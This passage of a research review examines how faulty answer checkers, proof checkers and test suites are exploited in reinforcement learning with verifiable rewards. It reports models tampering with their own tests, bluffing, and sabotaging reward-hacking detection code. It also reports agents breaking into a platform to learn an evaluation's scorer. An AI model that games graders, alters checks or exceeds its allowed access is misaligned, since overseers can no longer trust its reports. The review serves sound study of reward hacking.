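GPT-5 Nano gave a shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks. On the easiest of the four levels, no model gave more than two shortcuts. More computation for reasoning led GPT-5 Mini to give more of both kinds of accepted answer, shortcuts and real rules.

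None of the models trained without checker rewards gave any shortcuts, which Helff and colleagues take as evidence that RLVR causes the behaviour. The comparison is suggestive but has gaps. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the GPT models, so the researchers had to presume which ones received RLVR. Two OLMo-3 models that are known to have received it also gave no shortcuts, though OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, gave a few. A weak model may also list the labels because it cannot find the rule.

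A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the check on renamed trains. The maximum reward was 10, and they recorded both scores throughout.

With the original checker as grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the true score, measured on renamed trains, levelled off without falling. By the end of the run they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renamed trains as grader, the gap stayed close to zero. The runs differed only in the checker, so the incentive to use shortcuts must have come from the checker. The experiment covers one model size and one type of puzzle.

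Renaming blocks only answers that rely on names. A policy could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming but might fail on a new train. To test for a general rule, the checker would also need trains that the policy had not seen.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof removes the problem of untested inputs. A proof that a function sorts every list, for example, covers lists with repeats. Wrong reasoning cannot pass Lean's kernel unless the kernel has a bug. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that this certainty applies only to the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check the translation.

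A translation can go wrong by making the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem then has a valid proof whatever it claims. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. For example, "if n is a natural number smaller than 0, then n = 7" is true because no natural number is smaller than 0, and it would still be true with 8 in place of 7.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of the letters a and b that repeats with a minimal period N, meaning that N is the shortest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The formal version had two assumptions:

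1. Shifting the sequence by N places leaves it unchanged.
2. No natural number smaller than N has this property.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. N is greater than 0, so the second assumption is false for every sequence. A prover could derive the contradiction in a line or two and prove the conclusion without combinatorics. Requiring the smaller number to be positive would have avoided the contradiction, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

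Other faults make a true statement impossible to prove. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. In one problem from FormalMath, another benchmark, the task is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, because b = a + 2 gives the same value. For example, a = 1 gives 2, and b = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In Lean, 9 − 12 is 0, so b = 3 gives 5 instead. No other value of b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false. If a developer used it for training, the checker would correctly reject every attempt, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

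The audit covered five benchmarks in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems. Automated tools produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero, and many versions overlap, so the total is not a count of separate errors. On one benchmark, using a language model to filter out false alarms reduced the number of findings by 35%.

For 398 findings, the tools gave a mechanical certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample. Half of these (199) came from one benchmark that stated its problems as axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver could "prove" a statement by citing it. The tools recognise only certain patterns, so the audit doesn't count statements that are consistent and provable but don't mean what was intended.

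To see how the faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead, because they are easier to prove. For example, an automated prover called Aristotle solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the prover found a trivial proof.

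Expert review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 research papers by hand. After reviewing every statement, they had two AI models search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. They also found that seven published theorems were false as printed because each lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

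Browning and colleagues corrected the errors before releasing the statements. By October 2026, provers had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them, and nobody had reported another mistranslation. The researchers contrast their dataset with FormalConjectures, a much larger collection of 3,604 formal statements. By then, its maintainers had made 511 corrections for mistranslation.

Ten months of expert work for every 50 statements is impractical for a developer who wants to train on many thousands. Software can do the translation instead, but then its errors determine how reliable the reward is. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though each had a formal proof. By comparison, the ordinary answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested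 on mathematics had a precision of about 99%.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug sometimes made Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter tool for evaluating submitted proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they show that a prover's output can trigger such a bug.

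### Graders that the policy can alter

Coding agents can often run commands and edit files. If those files include the tests, changing the tests may be easier than solving the task, and then even good tests provide no protection.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa and colleagues, is an environment for studying this. It gives the policy a task and tests that the policy can overwrite, and separately measures whether the policy solved the task. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stopped rising.

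Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on worked examples from another model before reinforcement learning, and only 1.2% of the examples involved tampering. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 training steps, and their true reward collapsed. At the peak, tampering occurred in 80% to 90% of attempts. About the same number of models tampered when trained without the examples, so the experiment does not show that the examples made tampering more common, but the damage was worse in the models that had seen them.

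A policy that stops tampering may start again. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed, and it went back to ordinary solutions. Later attempts succeeded, and tampering became its main behaviour. Tampering returned most readily when the policy earned little reward from honest work. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the reward for responses whose internal activity resembled a shortcut, tampering fell to 24.9% and the share of solved problems rose to 12%.

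*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined whether learning to cheat on tests affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to exploit graders, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to exploit them, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the training tasks, including by cooperating with users who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

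Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept exploiting the grader. The researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose vulnerable environments, so the results show that a faulty grader can cause wider misbehaviour as well as reward bad code, but not how often this would happen in normal training.

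Agents can look for information about the grader beyond the files that a developer leaves accessible. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently more to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal its answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tasks in which agents use software tools and scripts grade the results. Depending on the model, between 0% and 22.3% of attempts exploited the grader. Strengthening the graders reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks completed. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. Developers can also run the final tests on a separate machine, using copies the policy could never edit. This prevents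 the policy from changing the tests, but a program that wrongly deletes repeated numbers will still pass if none of the test lists contains a repeat.

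## What a check of the final answer leaves ungraded

An answer checker ignores nonsense outside the final answer, so training puts no direct pressure on the rest of the response, which can improve, get worse or drift. This matters most for the reasoning before the answer and for how readily the model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

### Right answers from invalid steps

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so x + y and z are each at most 4. The region is a prism with base area 8 and height 4, so its volume is 32.

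The model instead described the region as a flat square, with two corners at negative coordinates that the problem rules out. It gave the square an area of 256, although a square with those corners has an area of 128. It then multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason and got 32. An exact check of the final answer gives this solution the full reward because 32 is correct.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often right final answers come from flawed solutions, meaning solutions with at least one invalid step. They used the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge. In three models that they had not yet trained, 20% to 40% of the right answers came from flawed solutions. They then trained one of the three, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a checker. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%.

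*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It finds that RLVR raises the success rate on this measure for any number of attempts per problem up to 1,024, probably because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while 30% of its right answers still come from flawed reasoning. Sound solutions then rise from 28% to 49% of all responses, and flawed solutions with right answers, which also earn a reward, rise from 12% to 21%.

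On some hard problems, the indirect pressure towards sound reasoning seems to fail. Chen and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and examined the problems that each model solved less than 10% of the time before training. For 17% to 30% of these problems, depending on the model, at least one answer was rewarded during training, but the trained model still solved the problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-5 mini rated the reasoning behind the smallest model's right answers. The ratings stayed low throughout training for many of the problems that the model failed to learn, but rose substantially for the hard problems that it learned to solve.

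Ensuring that every group of eight responses contained a correct one did not help, so a shortage of rewards was not the cause. A faulty method that happens to give 32 once is unlikely to work on another problem, which may explain why the model learned so little from being rewarded for it. Chen and colleagues believe that the model represents these problems poorly to begin with, which would make its invalid reasoning more a symptom than a cause of its difficulty with them.

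Developers can't find the flawed solutions from the checker's verdicts alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for accepted errors in general. The proof compares two training runs that use the same checker. Every accepted response is correct in one run, and some are wrong in the other. The rewards, responses and weight updates follow the same pattern in both runs, so any alarm based on these records would go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the alarm has no other information about correctness. A mathematician who reads the solutions has such information, but can't read millions of them.

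### Reasoning that is hard to read

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for using tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. It put no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. This freedom had some benefits. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training, probably because rechecking a solution helps the model get the right answer.

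The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither fault reduced the model's reward if the final answer was right.

For the next model, *DeepSeek-R1* describes two remedies. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the language became steadily more mixed without it. Maths scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

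A program calculates the language-consistency reward exactly, but the reward measures the share of words in the target language, not how clear the reasoning is. If the target is English, reasoning with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words scores 0.9. Adding 1,000 words of English filler would raise the score to 0.95 and make the reasoning harder to follow. DeepSeek doesn't report that its models did this.

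### Guessing instead of abstaining

A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right, however small.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models continue to state falsehoods confidently. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, where a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

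The same arithmetic applies in training. Suppose a GRPO group contains 10 abstentions and 10 guesses, one of which is right. The right guess has an advantage of about +4.36, while the nine wrong guesses and the ten abstentions each have about −0.23. The guesses have an average advantage of +0.23, so training makes guessing more common.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, then guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3:

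| Chance of being right | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The checker then has to recognise an abstention, and a correct answer that it wrongly rejects now scores −3 instead of 0. If the checker falsely rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 83%, rather than 75%. A policy trained with this checker would learn to abstain on some questions that the designer wanted it to answer.

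### When training teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards for claims that are not checked. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program confirms the failure. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model is always rewarded for answering "correct" without any check, even when the function is buggy.

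Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's input makes the code fail. Bluffing with the unchecked answer gets b, and an honest attempt to show the bug gets pr on average, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if pr > b. One of the code models started with p = 0.735. At that rate, equal rewards would favor bluffing, and r would have to be more than about 1.36 times b to favor honesty.

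The researchers tested this rule in seven settings. Four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Two used the Python task with different models, and one used school arithmetic with the option of saying "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

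The model also stayed honest in some runs where the ratio started slightly below 1, because it got better at the task during training. In one logic setting with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before the honest attempts disappeared.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the check with one that rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but improving did not increase the model's reward. In nine pairs of runs with ratios below 1, five of the runs with the real check stayed honest, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

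Rewarding honest answers too heavily made the two code models worse at recognising correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the share they classified as correct fell during training from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

The collapsed models retained some ability to tell true from false. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one starting model's internal activations on the logic task, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. Given one statement that followed from the facts and one that did not, the classifier ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

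In the arithmetic setting, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so with any penalty for wrong answers above about 2.3, abstaining earned more reward on average than answering. In two runs at a ratio equivalent to a penalty of about 9, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every question, including many it could have solved. It kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3. The threshold t assumes that a model judges its confidence question by question, but training can push it towards answering or abstaining on all questions, whatever its confidence on each one.

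These models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most results near the threshold rest on one or a few runs. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately rewarded bluffs. On the Python task, they had hidden tests that would have caught the inserted bugs, but they left those tests out of the reward to imitate bugs that tests miss.

### Adding a learned judge

Developers could grade the reasoning along with the answer. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer.

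GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so a flawed solution can be encouraged early in training and discouraged later. In a group with one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5 and each flawed solution has an advantage of +0.71. With five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5 and the advantage is −0.71. The researchers wanted this shift because treating flawed solutions as wrong from the start had improved the final results in an earlier trial but slowed early progress.

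With the new reward, the share of flawed solutions fell. The policy also did better at nearly every checkpoint than one trained on answers alone, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Using a judge brings back the weaknesses of learned graders, although a model gains nothing by fooling it when the final answer is wrong. Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models flagged harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. They trained their own judge on labels from Qwen3-32B, so it may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

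### An exact grader for reasons

A program can grade reasoning exactly only if someone can write the rules for valid reasoning as code. Proof checkers do this for formal mathematics. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* does it for access rules, which determine whether to allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the data's destination, with 124,416 possible combinations. The model being trained has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it.

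Because a program can go through every combination, it can find each smallest set of features that settles a decision whatever the values of the others. The true score combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share of such a set that the explanation names:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features determine a decision, a response that names only those three gets a score of 1. A response that names eight features, including those three, has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so its score is about 0.55. The full reward also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

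The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this exact reward and with several weakened versions. They calculated the true score throughout every run. It started at 0.731, and two figures in a cell come from two runs:

| Grader used in training | True score after 150 steps | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
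| Whether the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Exact score with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Exact score with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model identifies the named features | 0.865 | 26 |

Grading only the decision is equivalent to checking only a final answer. The model almost always stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group usually earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. The small fall in the true score is within the margin of error. But in a repeat of the experiment with different software, one run with this grader ended 0.094 below the run with the exact reward, even though the reward from this grader stayed at the maximum.

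The grader that checked whether the named features determined the decision did more harm. It was a program with an exact formula, but the formula left out precision, so naming extra features never lowered the reward. The model exploited this by naming more of them. In the first run, the reward on new requests reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

Before training, the researchers tested the graders on pairs of prepared explanations. The decision-only grader preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. The grader that the model later exploited preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. How often a grader errs therefore matters less than whether its errors reward something the model can easily do more of.

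The harm from this grader recurred in all ten runs of the repeated experiment, and in seven of them it was clearly larger than the margin of error. The true score ended only 0.017 to 0.096 below that of comparable runs with the exact reward, compared with about 0.22 below in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain why the harm was smaller.

Using the language model as part of a grader did no measurable harm, though only one run tested this. The model only identified which features an explanation named, and a program calculated the score.

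Even the exact score can fail to reveal padding. The researchers tested the trained models on real, published access rules that were not in the training data. The model that had learned to add features still named nearly all of them, yet it had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained with the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error, but on these rules the formula gave enough credit for recall to hide the unnecessary features.

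## How wrongly accepted answers spread during training

A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 20 may only slow a policy's learning, or it may ruin the policy. The outcome depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a checker sometimes returns a random verdict, so the policy cannot make these errors more frequent. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the response, such as a particular word, and the policy can learn to trigger it.

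### The signal that random errors leave

Let r* be the intended reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ⁺ be the false-acceptance rate and ρ⁻ the false-rejection rate. A wrong response then earns a reward with probability ρ⁺, and a correct one with probability 1 − ρ⁻. A single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward. Since ρ⁺ is part of every response's expected reward, the subtraction removes it. What remains is the difference between a correct and a wrong response:

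J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts 4% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.86, so the training signal is 14% weaker than with a perfect checker. At a J of 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives, in an idealised model of training, that wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When J is positive, noise mainly affects how long wrong answers take to die out. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agree with this model on the direction of learning, but that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J. With a J of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances,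 compared with 20.8 without errors.

With a KL penalty, noise should lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. If the errors are random, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of a correct response by e^(J/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting policy is right 2% of the time. The best policy is then right 99.8% of the time if J is 1, but only 13% of the time if J is 0.2, and longer training does not help.

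### Flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much noise training can withstand. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and no KL penalty, and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed (J = 0.2), the model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

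J does not correctly predict the outcome for every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

They flipped the rewards of all four responses to a question together because they expected that flipping single responses would only slow learning. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found single flips more harmful than group flips. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The GRPO formula may explain the difference. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the policy does not change, whereas flipping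 one gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.65.

### Why hard problems are dangerous

Suppose 2% of a policy's attempts at a hard problem are right. The checker accepts 85% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

(0.02 × 0.85) / (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.066, or about 26%

If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the chance rises to about 94.5%, but J increases only from 0.80 to 0.849.

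GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which false acceptances inflate when real successes are rare. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by that standard deviation:

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Accepted answers that are right | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 7.1 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.80 | 26% | 3.2 |
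| 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 100% | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 0.849 | 94.5% | 6.4 |

The second and third checkers have the same J, but the one with false acceptances leaves half the signal. This may partly explain why false acceptances did more harm in the code experiments.

Random grading errors don't turn training in the wrong direction, even when 74% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.05, which is below the group average of 0.066, while right answers average 0.85. The rewards for wrong answers are spread over many different mistakes.

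Now suppose that all the false acceptances come from one shortcut, which the policy uses in 4.9% of its attempts and the checker always accepts. The false-acceptance rate is still 5% and J is still 0.80. But the shortcut always gets a reward of 1, more than a right answer gets on average, and it starts out more than twice as common as right answers, so training will reinforce it faster. J doesn't reflect this because it averages the shortcut with all the other mistakes.

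### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when a policy shifts towards wrong responses that the checker accepts, which they call "hacks". They assume that the checker never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that each update follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Every response is then correct, rejected or a hack. They track the hacked share, q, the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks.

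Accuracy can rise even as the hacked share grows. If the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 25% to 40%, correct responses increase from 30% to 36% of the total. If the hacked share rose to 60% instead, correct responses would fall to 24%, and the run would meet the definition of reward hacking.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three kinds of response are connected inside the model. For each kind, let s be the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises the log probability of that kind fastest. With G for correct responses, H for hacks and N for rejected ones, the hacked share grows exactly when

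(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. For example, learning to write short, tidy programs might favour correct programs, but favour incomplete ones that pass weak tests even more. The term can also be negative, and then learning to be correct works against hacks.

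The second term is the hack bias, which is never negative. Hacks make up a fraction q of the accepted responses that training reinforces, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. If the leakage is −0.2 and the squared distance |s_H − s_G|² is 1, the hacks' share of accepted responses shrinks when it is below 20% and grows when it is above. Both terms change during training, so the condition applies only to the current moment.

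The simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses, one of each kind. Each response has an adjustable number θ, and its probability is proportional to e^θ. Let p be the acceptance rate, p_G + p_H. Raising θ_G by a small amount raises p at a rate of p_G(1 − p), and raising θ_H does so at a rate of p_H(1 − p). Gradient training changes each θ at these rates. The log odds of the hack against the correct response are θ_H − θ_G, so they grow at a rate of

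(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

The hacked share therefore grows exactly when the hack starts out likelier than the correct response, even though the two earn the same reward. Solving these equations for a policy that starts with a 20% chance of the correct response and a 30% chance of the hack gives the following course:

| Accepted | Correct | Hack | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
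| 90% | 28% | 62% | 69% |
| 98% | 22% | 76% | 78% |
| 99.8% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy rises and then falls, much as gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models, although this checker's verdicts never change. Reaching the last row takes about nine times as long as reaching the one before it, because the policy learns from the contrast between accepted and rejected responses, and few rejected responses remain. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the correct response would come to dominate in the same way. A KL penalty would preserve the starting odds between the two, but the hacked share would still be 60%.

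The same weights produce all of a language model's responses, so the starting odds of hacks and correct responses may not alone decide which spread. Moya and colleagues tested a model with 0.5 billion parameters on replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, along with some rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would favour hacks even from an equal start.

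### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues varied the error while keeping the task fixed. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker with one deliberate fault in each run. The problems were newly generated, and a fault-free copy of the checker measured the true accuracy. Before training, the Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 20.6% of the time and the OLMo model, with 7 billion, 16.2%. After training, their accuracy on 500 new problems was as follows:

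| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
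| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random faults mostly slowed learning, although OLMo ended well below its clean result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The last two faults differ by only one word, but the models kept much of their progress under one, while the other destroyed their accuracy.

The outputs explain the difference. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once almost every response earned the reward, it no longer pushed them to improve. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code, which they could not run, and then made up its output, so this trigger came with a method that gives wrong answers.

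To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses containing it would have under an exact checker. Suppose a policy is right half the time, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If responses with a certain phrase are right 60% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

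| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was no better a sign of a correct answer, but at the start of training the model used it less than half as often as "Reason step by". The model learned to solve the problems without using "Let me verify", so the fault did no harm.

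When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit this fault and learned almost as well as with a clean checker, probably because correct sums soon earned more reward. When it accepted "python" 80% of the time, the fault severely delayed learning but no longer destroyed it. A Qwen model already fine-tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python" on these problems, so it was never rewarded for doing so.

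The number of errors at the start did not reliably predict the damage. The checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them only above it or only below it, even though the one-sided checkers accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to give answers that are too high or too low.

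Their results are also relevant to the faulty answer checker that Xin found, which accepts errors of up to one part in 10,000. At that tolerance, the instruction-tuned Qwen model stopped improving early but did not collapse, as it did at wider tolerances. The answers in this task had several decimal places, so a near miss was easier to produce than it would have been on problems with small whole-number answers.

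By contrast, a model can still learn when the checker wrongly rejects a huge number of correct answers. When the checker rejected every response in English, almost nothing earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

### Errors in a real test suite

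The planted faults were designed to be easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and a later project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or only the additional ones as the reward. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

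The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points relative to the stronger tests. But on tasks held out from training, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the true gap was probably no more than 0.75 points. Only about half of the extra rewards went to incorrect programs. The rest went to correct programs that the stronger tests wrongly rejected.

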